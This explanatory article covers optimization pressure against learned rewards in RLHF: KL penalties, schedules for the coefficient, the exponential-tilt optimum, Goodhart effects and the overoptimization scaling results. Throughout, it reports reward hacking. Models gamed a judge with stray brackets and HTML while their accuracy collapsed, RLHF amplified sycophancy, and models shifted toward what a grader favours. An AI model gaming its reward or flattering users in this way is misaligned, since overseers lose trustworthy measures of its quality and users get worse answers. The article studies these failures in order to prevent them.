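# Scheduling optimization pressure against a learned reward over the course of training

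## What is optimization pressure against a learned reward, and how can it be scheduled?

Optimization pressure against a learned reward is how strongly training favours outputs that score well on an imperfect measure of quality over outputs like those the model produced before. The subject belongs mostly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that turned raw language models into chat assistants. A model writes responses, a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The second model learned to score from a limited set of human judgements, so some of its scores are wrong. The first model tends to improve for a while and then, if training continues, to gain reward by exploiting these errors. Scheduling the pressure means changing its strength during a run according to some rule. The obvious schedule to try starts with weak pressure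 and increases it later, in the hope that the model makes real improvements before it finds the errors.

### From imitation to a learned reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a whole response. This makes the model a *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing among actions. In the usual simplification, described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), the prompt $x$ is the situation, the whole response $y$ is one action, and the response does not affect the next prompt. The policy is then a conditional distribution, $\pi(y\mid x)$, which training changes.

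Developers usually begin with imitation. In supervised fine-tuning they collect good responses and raise the probability that the model gives to them. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did this with Reddit posts and the summaries that the posters themselves had written. They also named the weakness of the method: the imitation loss treats an invented fact and a harmless synonym alike, and it pushes the model to reproduce the poor examples along with the good. So they asked people to compare summaries two at a time, gathered 64,832 such comparisons, and fitted a reward model to them. The fitting assumes that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

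$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A score gap of zero means even odds, a gap of one means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scored option, and a gap of two means an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this reward to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times its size trained only by imitation.

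But *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies a distribution shift, because developers fit the reward model to responses from the supervised policy and then apply it to a policy that moves further from that one with every update. How much this matters depends on the task. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) compared a reward model fitted once with one repeatedly retrained on the current policy's output. For Reddit summaries, labelers preferred the policy with the retrained reward 71% of the time. For continuing a text in a cheerful or descriptive style, retraining made no real difference.

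### Proxy reward and true reward

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true reward from the proxy reward. The *true reward* is what the designers want but cannot compute. The *proxy reward* stands in for it during training, and may be a reward model, a mechanical rule, or another language model acting as judge. *Reward hacking* is a rise in proxy reward that comes from exploiting its errors, without a matching gain in true reward. In one experiment, a small model learned grade-school mathematics from the scores of a judge that was given the correct answers. Without any restraint, the model began printing surplus brackets and HTML tags, and the judge's scores rose sharply while real accuracy peaked early and then collapsed. A larger model in the same set-up fell from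 37.5% correct before training to 1.9% after it.

To study this without endless human labelling, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels and could then track both scores throughout. *Overoptimization* is the stage at which the proxy score still rises while the true (here, gold) score falls. In a medical run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where the proxy was a rubric (a list of written criteria), the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240. The proxy score kept rising to 72%, but by step 600 the policy was worse than it had been at step 240. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model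 improves on the proxy even for new prompts, but its true score falls.

The worry has spread beyond the technical literature. The forum post *We need to RL less* and the economist Acemoglu (2026), in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, both blame recent models' cheating on training that pushes too hard for high scores. However, Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less. Some measurements support the complaint. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a model's behavior shifts towards what it believes a grader favours. The evaluation group Apollo Research, which ran the study with OpenAI, gives the average shift in its summary as 33% for an unmodified open model and 86% for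 a copy trained to hack rewards. The forum post proposes less reinforcement learning overall, on easier tasks, but does not discuss timing.

### The objective

The standard restraint is a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, normally a frozen copy of the supervised model from which training starts. The policy then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

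The first term is the average proxy reward of the policy's own responses. The second is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference, multiplied by a weight $\beta$, the *KL coefficient*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. By the formula that Gao and colleagues use, drawing 1,000 responses from the reference policy and keeping only the highest-scoring one gives a divergence of about 6 nats. Keeping the best of 60,000 gives about 10.

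Suppose the reference policy gives some error-exploiting response a probability of one in a million, and the trained policy raises it to one in two without changing the relative probabilities of the other responses. The KL divergence is then about 6.2 nats. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.62 units of reward, so the change improves the penalized objective only if it raises the average proxy reward by more than that. With $\beta = 0.02$, the increase only has to exceed about 0.12. The penalty would be the same for an excellent response that was equally rare under the reference policy, because it depends on the responses' probabilities and not on their quality.

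Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its responses near those on which the reward model was trained. In Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, labelers judged only the style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Ackermann and colleagues note, however, that the penalty slows learning, and that the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards.

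### Two meanings of pressure

"More pressure" can mean a smaller $\beta$, which gives the proxy reward more weight relative to staying close to the reference policy. It can also mean a larger KL divergence from the reference policy. The KL divergence usually rises with $1/\beta$, but either can change without the other.

Gao and colleagues kept $\beta$ at zero throughout most of their reinforcement learning runs, yet the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, so in some experiments they used a feedback rule that adjusted $\beta$ to hold the divergence near a chosen value, 8 nats in one of them. Under such a rule, $\beta$ can keep changing while the divergence stays roughly constant.

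Distance is the more informative of the two within one training method, but it is less useful for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than picking the best of many samples to produce the same improvement or the same damage. A policy's phrasing can drift in ways that add KL without affecting either reward, while a small, targeted change can alter its behavior substantially and add very little.

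A run at constant $\beta$ is therefore already gradual in one sense, since it starts at the reference policy and moves away from it. The KL divergence is at its minimum at the start, so its slope is zero and the penalty only begins to pull the policy back once the policy has moved. A large $\beta$ early in training therefore limits how far the policy can get more than it slows the first steps, and lowering $\beta$ later lets the policy move further.

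### What can change during a run

Six controls alter the pressure, and developers can vary any of them over time.

| Control | More pressure means | What it changes directly |
|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient $\beta$ | a lower value | the weight of the penalty |
| Target KL | a higher value | the permitted distance, with $\beta$ following |
| Number of steps | a longer run | the distance, until the policy settles |
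| Learning rate | a higher value | the distance covered per step |
| Weight on an imitation loss | a lower value | the pull towards a set of example texts |
| Reference policy | a more recent policy | the point from which the penalty measures |

If a team has dropped the KL penalty, the first two controls are unavailable, and the optimization pressure depends mostly on the length of the run and the learning rate. Lowering the learning rate during training, which is routine in deep learning, is therefore also a way of scheduling the pressure. It makes the policy change more slowly late in the run, so it tends to counteract a falling $\beta$.

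The imitation loss resembles the KL penalty, but it averages over the example texts instead of over what the policy now writes. Lambert describes the version in OpenAI's InstructGPT, which added a term to the objective, with weight $\gamma$, that rewards the policy for keeping ordinary pretraining text probable. In the made-up case above, if the reference policy matched the example texts exactly, the exploit would add 6.2 nats to the KL penalty. The imitation loss would rise by only 0.7 nats, because every ordinary response keeps half its former probability. An imitation term is therefore good at preventing forgetting but much weaker at preventing a single strange new behavior, and evidence about relaxing one of these terms does not automatically apply to the other.

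Changing the reference policy has the least obvious effect. When the current policy becomes the reference, the measured KL divergence drops to zero and the policy can move further, although its distance from the original supervised model has not changed. Real recipes combine several of these controls. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes one with a KL penalty, an imitation loss on the supervised data, and a reference that is the supervised model in the first round and the previous round's checkpoint in later ones. In this recipe, the pressure rises between rounds even if $\beta$ stays constant.

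### The hypothesis

For a fixed starting policy and a fixed proxy reward, the hypothesis is that a run in which $\beta_t$, the coefficient at step $t$, starts large and declines ends with more true reward, or with less reward hacking, than a run under constant pressure. Gradually lowering such a coefficient is called *annealing* in machine learning, and here it increases the pressure.

Whether a schedule appears to help depends on which constant-$\beta$ run it is compared with. It may beat a run that used the final, small $\beta$ from the beginning only because its policy has moved less far from the reference policy by the last step, a benefit that a shorter run would also have given. A higher proxy score shows only that the schedule optimized the learned reward better, and the true reward may not have improved if the learned reward is wrong. A stricter test compares true reward at equal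 KL divergence. The *KL-reward frontier* is the curve of the best true reward that a method reaches at each KL divergence, and a schedule helps in the strong sense only if it raises this curve.

One reason to expect it might is that a reward model's scores are mostly right close to the reference policy, so a policy under a low ceiling has little to gain except by real improvement. When the ceiling is raised, the policy starts from better responses and may find more good ones nearby before it finds an exploit. Ackermann and colleagues saw something similar in runs that periodically replaced the reference policy. After the reward had levelled off, the reward model's error on the policy's current responses fell, so the next stage began where the reward model was more accurate.

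Another reason to raise the pressure slowly is that it gives developers more time between the first odd responses and the point where the exploit has taken over. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends that they watch for disagreement among checkers and for responses that combine unusually high reward with weak independent support. The extra time helps only if someone is watching and is prepared to stop training, because a slower schedule doesn't change where training ends up.

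The main objection to scheduling is that, for any given $\beta$, the objective has exactly one best policy, which depends only on the reference, the proxy reward and $\beta$. Two runs that differ only in their schedules will therefore end with the same policy if they finish at the same $\beta$ and reach the optimum. The schedule can matter only if training stops short of the optimum or gets stuck on the way. Training of large models does both, so scheduling could still help, but any benefit would depend on imperfect optimization and would have to be shown by experiment.

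A gentler route might also make matters worse, because annealing is usually meant to find a higher optimum than a direct push would. If exploits earn the highest proxy scores, a smoother climb may only reach them more reliably, where a rougher run would have stalled or visibly broken down. The strong early pull toward the reference policy may cause trouble too. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that policies trained more conservatively on fixed data hacked the reward more during later online training. The first stage used direct preference optimization, which fits a policy to human comparisons without a separate reward model, and a larger $\beta$ held the policy closer to its reference. The high-$\beta$ policies did write responses closer to the reward model's training data, as one would hope. But the reward model's uncertainty about those responses increased steadily with $\beta$, apparently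 because the policies had become less varied and the members of the reward ensemble disagreed within the narrower range. The experiment switched training methods instead of gradually relaxing a single penalty, so it is only indirect evidence against the hypothesis.

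## How does true reward change as the pressure rises?

A short formula gives the best policy for each value of the KL coefficient. Following that formula as $\beta$ falls shows what extra pressure does to true reward, provided that training actually reaches the best policy at each stage. The formula is simplest in terms of the pressure $L = 1/\beta$. For a single prompt, the best policy is

$$\pi_L(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{L r(y)}}{Z_L}, \qquad Z_L = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{L r(y)}$$

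The exponential factor favours responses with high proxy reward, and dividing by $Z_L$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Statisticians call the result an *exponential tilt* of the reference policy. To see why it is the best policy, take any policy $\pi$ and write out its divergence from $\pi_L$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_L) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - L\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \log Z_L$$

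Rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \tfrac{1}{L} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \tfrac{1}{L}\big(\log Z_L - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_L)\big)$$

The left side is the training objective. On the right, only the last divergence depends on $\pi$, and it is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi_L$ and positive otherwise. So $\pi_L$ is the unique optimum. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) both start from this tilt. In both papers $\beta$ is the pressure itself, whereas here a larger $\beta$ means less pressure.

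At $L=0$ the tilted policy is the reference policy. As $L$ grows, it concentrates on the responses with the highest proxy reward. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) points out that tilted policies achieve the highest possible proxy reward at each KL divergence. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm used in much of this work, only approximates them, and Shapira and colleagues expect the approximation to be good only near convergence and with a flexible enough model.

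### The slope of true reward

Differentiating the formula gives the rate at which each response gains probability:

$$\frac{d\,\pi_L(y)}{dL} = \pi_L(y)\,\big(r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_L}[r]\big)$$

A response becomes more common as long as its proxy reward beats the policy's current average, and less common once the average has overtaken it. Let $v(y)$ be the true reward. Multiplying both sides by $v(y)$ and summing over responses gives the slope of expected true reward:

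$$\frac{d}{dL}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_L}[v] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_L}[v\,r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_L}[v]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_L}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_L}(v, r)$$

The covariance is positive when responses with above-average proxy reward also tend to have above-average true reward. True reward rises while the covariance is positive, peaks where it reaches zero, and falls once it is negative. Replacing $v$ with $r$ turns the covariance into the variance of the proxy reward, which cannot be negative, so proxy reward never falls as the pressure rises. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same identity to explain how a proxy can keep improving while the true value stalls or declines.

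The covariance in this identity is taken over the current policy's responses. A developer who checks the reward model only on the reference policy's responses therefore learns the initial slope but nothing about later slopes.

The initial slope has some predictive value. Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored the responses with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then picked the highest-scoring of $N$ fresh samples. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as the sign of the covariance predicts. They warn that the sign can flip under strong pressure if rare responses have extremely high proxy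 reward.

The same KL coefficient applies to every prompt, but the covariance varies between prompts. The slope over a whole training set is the average of the within-prompt covariances, so even the best overall pressure may be too high for some prompts and too low for others.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, one of which is an exploit that the proxy reward badly overrates.

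| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.899 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.100 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 2 | −1 |

At $L=2$, the three weights before rescaling are 0.899, $0.1 \times e^2 = 0.739$ and $0.001 \times e^4 = 0.055$, which add up to 1.693. Dividing by that total gives probabilities of 0.531, 0.437 and 0.032. Expected true reward is then $0.437 - 0.032$, or about 0.40. The same calculation at other pressures gives:

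| $L$ | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.763 | 0.231 | 0.006 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.531 | 0.437 | 0.032 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.272 | 0.607 | 0.122 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 0.096 | 0.585 | 0.319 | 1.22 | 0.27 | 2.66 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.393 | 0.583 | 1.56 | −0.19 | 4.17 |

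If we set the covariance to zero and write $u = e^L$, we get $u^2 + 8.99u - 449.5 = 0$. The positive solution is $u \approx 17.18$, so expected true reward peaks at $L \approx 2.84$, or $\beta \approx 0.35$, where it is about 0.49.

This proxy is excellent by ordinary standards, since its correlation with true reward is 0.95 among the reference policy's responses. At the best pressure, the exploit already makes up 10% of responses. True reward keeps rising until that point because the good response is still gaining share faster than the exploit.

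### Why a rare exploit appears late and then spreads fast

The exploit's probability grows fastest in relative terms from the start. Between $L=0$ and $L=1$ it rises more than sixfold, while the good response's probability only a little more than doubles. But the exploit starts at about one in a thousand, so it is still rare at $L=1$, and true reward more than doubles over the same interval.

A general rule follows from the formula. If an exploit has reference probability $p$, and its proxy reward exceeds that of every other response by the same margin $\Delta$, its odds multiply by $e^{\Delta}$ with each unit of pressure. It reaches a probability of one half at

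$$L_{\text{half}} = \frac{1}{\Delta}\log\frac{1-p}{p}$$

For $p$ of one in a million and $\Delta = 1$, the probability of the exploit reaches 50% at $L = 13.8$. It is only 0.1% at half that pressure and 1% at $L = 9.2$, two-thirds of the way, so nearly all of the increase happens in the last third.

Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a model of this kind, with one acceptable output and many bad ones that the proxy overrates. Suppose the bad outputs have a combined probability of one in a thousand under the reference policy, and that their true reward is 1 below the acceptable output's and their proxy reward is 1 above it. The proxy's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses is then only 0.004, but the bad outputs together become more likely than the acceptable one at $L \approx 6.9$. They are also hard to find in advance by having people label the reference policy's responses.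 If 1,000 different bad outputs share that probability equally, a million labelled samples will still miss about 370 of them.

The same difficulty affects attempts to compute the curve without any training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates the tilted policy by sampling 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference policy and reweighting them by the exponential factor, then estimates the gold reward and the KL divergence from the reweighted responses. The best gold reward along the computed curve grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, so adding data helps only slowly. However, an exploit that the reference policy produces once in a million responses would appear in fewer than 1% of these sets of 8,192, so the computed curve could keep rising at a pressure where the true reward had already collapsed.

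### How many peaks can there be?

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that, as the pressure rises, true reward can only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem covers any true reward and a broad family of methods that includes the tilt.

That claim is too general. It holds for the tilt if the average true reward at each proxy score changes direction at most once as the score increases. The example above meets this condition because the average rises from 0 to 1 and then falls to −1. Now suppose we add a fourth response with a reference probability of one in ten million, a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of 2. Expected true reward still peaks near $L=2.84$ and drops below −0.5 by $L=7$, but it then climbs towards 2 as the fourth response's probability approaches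 1. So a fall in true reward does not prove that further pressure can only lower it, although a developer would need a good reason to rely on a recovery.

### Errors that are independent of quality

The mildest kind of error is random noise. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus a noise term $z$ that, among the reference policy's responses, is independent of true reward. The tilting factor $e^{L(v+z)}$ then splits into $e^{Lv}$ times $e^{Lz}$, so $v$ and $z$ remain independent at every pressure. Their covariance stays at zero, which leaves

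$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_L}(v,\, v+z) = \mathrm{Var}_{\pi_L}(v) \ge 0$$

True reward therefore never falls, as long as the noise has thin enough tails for $Z_L$ to be finite. Part of the pressure only selects for high noise. When true reward and noise are both normally distributed, the gain in proxy reward divides between them in proportion to their variances, so if the noise has four times the variance of true reward, true reward gets a fifth of the gain.

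Gao and colleagues derive the same split for responses selected by their proxy score. They call the effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Because the gold reward fell in their experiments, they conclude that such independent noise can't be the whole explanation. They attribute the fall mainly to the reward model failing on responses unlike its training data. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model may learn to prefer length without limit, even though extra length adds nothing beyond some point.

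Correlation between error and quality isn't enough to produce a peak either. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and find that, if goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, selecting for the proxy still raises the goal without limit. There is no peak because tilting a joint normal distribution shifts its averages but leaves its covariances unchanged, so true reward may rise or fall as pressure increases, but its slope is constant and can't change sign. A rise followed by a fall requires the relationship between proxy and true reward to differ between the highest-scoring responses and typical ones.

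Even thin-tailed errors can keep true reward bounded however strong the selection, as an example from Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso shows. The errors in their example average to zero at every level of quality, but they are large for mediocre responses and absent for very good and very bad ones. The highest proxy scores therefore come mostly from mediocre responses that are overrated by chance.

### Heavy-tailed errors

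*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) mainly studies proxy rewards that occasionally take enormous values. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a value $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a>0$. The paper proves that if the reference policy's proxy rewards have a heavy upper tail and a finite average, then for any target proxy reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy beats the target and stays within the limit.

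The construction picks a very high threshold and makes scores above it slightly more likely. Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $t^{-3}$. The reference policy then exceeds 10,000 once in a trillion responses. Raising that chance to one in a thousand adds about 15 to the average proxy reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats. Raising the chance of exceeding one million to one in 100,000 gives the same gain with about 0.0003 nats. Thin-tailed rewards do not allow this. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that if the tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, the gain is at most proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. For normally distributed rewards, a KL divergence of 0.02 nats allows a gain of at most 0.2 standard deviations.

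To apply the theorem to language models, Kwa and colleagues assume that adding a token has a deterministic outcome and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Both assumptions normally hold in this kind of training. They also assume that the true reward is light-tailed. A policy very close to the reference can then have hardly more true reward than the reference, however high its proxy reward. This part of the argument does not require error and quality to be independent.

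With tails this heavy, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, so the objective has no upper limit at any $\beta$. Equivalently, $Z_L$ is infinite for every $L$ above zero, and the tilted policy does not exist. Starting with a very large $\beta$ and lowering it slowly therefore gives no protection in principle. Holding the KL divergence at a target does not help either. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability of rare responses more heavily. It proves that this caps the proxy reward at any fixed divergence for a class of tails that includes some heavy ones.

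Strictly, this result does not apply to real models, because a model with a limited context can write only finitely many texts, so their rewards have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well. Under the formula for $L_{\text{half}}$, an exploit with a reference probability of one in a trillion and a proxy advantage of 1,000 takes over at $\beta \approx 36$, long before any ordinary exploit would. However, the theorem only proves that such policies exist. Training learns from the responses it samples, so it may never come across a one-in-a-trillion exploit unless milder versions lead towards it.

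Kwa and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model with PPO on a reward model's score plus an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". They adjusted $\beta$ during the run to target a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through, the text was reasonable but used "the" more than usual. By the end, the word filled the responses and the proxy reward had passed one billion. They note that clipping the rewards would have prevented this.

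Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they examined. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal, and scores for random tokens were either normal or ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high reward. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have required over 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Current overoptimization therefore probably comes more from errors that depend on quality than from heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues reconcile their measurements with Gao and colleagues' results in the same way. The two problems can also occur together. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a heavy-tailed error that is largest when the goal is low, and selecting for the proxy drives the goal to its minimum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) calculates that,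 with thick-tailed errors, safely selecting the top 1% by a proxy can require a correlation of 0.99995 with the goal, compared with 0.95 for the proxy in the three-response example.

### What the curve implies for a schedule

When the tilt exists, the theory gives a best pressure at which to stop, which is $L \approx 2.84$ in the example. The formula does not depend on time, so a schedule that ends at the optimum for $L=5$ finishes with a true reward of −0.19, however slowly it gets there.

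Finding the best pressure requires some measurements of true reward, because the proxy's scores keep rising smoothly while true reward peaks and then falls. Khalaf and colleagues' method starts from a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores. Whether any warning signs could replace true scores is a separate empirical question.

A policy can earn more true reward than the peak without moving further from the reference policy. In the example, the peak has a true reward of 0.49 at a KL divergence of 1.19 nats. A policy at the same divergence that never gave the exploit, and gave the good response 75% of the time, would earn a true reward of 0.75. Its proxy reward would be slightly lower than the peak policy's, 0.75 against 0.79, so an optimizer that uses only the proxy and the KL divergence would prefer the policy with less true reward. A schedule can raise the KL-reward frontier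 above this curve only if training ends somewhere other than the optimum of its objective, which requires the final policy to depend on the path taken during training.

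## Does a constant KL penalty prevent reward hacking?

A constant KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point, but in most experiments that track true reward, it doesn't lead to higher true reward at a given distance. Training with no penalty and stopping at the right moment is therefore a simple alternative to a schedule.

### The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as their gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized a policy, usually of 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy using PPO without a KL penalty and, separately, best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring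 of $n$ responses.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's gold score to zero. The gold scores followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, $a$ is the initial rate of improvement and $b$ is how quickly overoptimization reduces it. (The paper calls them $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but its $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

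To find the peak of the reinforcement learning curve, set its derivative to zero:

$$a - b\log d - b = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = b\,d^*$$

The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$, with a height of $a^2/4b$. (A caption in the paper's appendix gives $a/2b$ as the maximum score, but that is the peak's position.)

Writing $d = x\,d^*$ turns the reinforcement learning curve into $R_{\text{RL}} = R_{\text{RL}}(d^*)\,x(1-\log x)$, so the curve always has the same shape relative to its peak. A run that stops at half the peak's KL divergence achieves 95% of the maximum gain, compared with 92% at twice the peak's KL, 61% at four times, and none at about 7.4 times. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies therefore loses little by stopping early. A schedule whose only advantage is stopping closer to the peak can improve on a sensibly chosen stopping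 point by only a few percent.

In the reinforcement learning runs, $a$ was nearly the same for every proxy size while $b$ shrank smoothly as the proxies grew, so the gold score peaked later and higher with larger proxies. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

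Gao and colleagues also used the curve to predict what would happen if developers retrained the reward model along the way. Suppose there are $k$ stages, each covering a distance of $d/k$ with unchanged constants. Adding up the stages gives

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

which is $b\,d\log k$ more than a single stage would reach. They did not test this prediction, and they expected it to fail once the stages became very short.

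### The penalty acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty in one set of runs and varied its coefficient, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The curves of gold score against KL divergence overlapped. A larger coefficient made the policy settle at a smaller divergence but did not raise the KL-reward frontier, an effect they called "akin to early stopping". In an online discussion of the paper, its first author, posting as leogao, added that early stopping alone could reach any point on the frontier.

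At the same KL divergence, the penalized runs had higher proxy scores than the unpenalized run but no more gold reward, so the extra proxy reward was all error. The tilt formula predicts something like this, because a penalty pushes training towards the policies with the most proxy reward at each divergence. leogao instead guessed that penalized runs take many more steps to reach the same divergence and that the extra steps "do something weird". Both explanations could be true. Either way, a penalized policy and an early-stopped one at the same KL divergence are different policies, even though they earn the same gold score.

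Once a policy has settled under a KL penalty, further training doesn't change it, whereas a run without a penalty has to be stopped early. But choosing the right penalty coefficient requires the same knowledge of the true reward as choosing the right step to stop at, and the penalized run needs more compute to reach the same result.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before a run. leogao said that the team was less confident in it than in the rest of the paper, and that it had not appeared under some other settings, although it had reappeared in other environments.

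PPO already limits how far each update moves the policy from its immediate predecessor, which indirectly slows the policy's divergence from its starting point. They also reported that this indirect effect seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty did, and that they did not know why. If the observation is right, how fast a policy moves may matter as well as how far, and a schedule can control the speed.

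### The same curve without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt. Substituting this into the model of human choices lets developers fit the policy directly to comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, on the Reddit summarization task. The experiments used seven values of $\beta$ and models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset, in place of a gold reward.

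As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell for all three methods. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the results support the rise and fall but not specifically the curve's logarithmic term. The 1-billion-parameter models began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO barely overoptimized.

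A constant $\beta$ did not stop the policy from drifting during training. When $\beta$ was small, most runs reached their highest win rate within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. After that, the KL divergence kept growing and the win rate fell.

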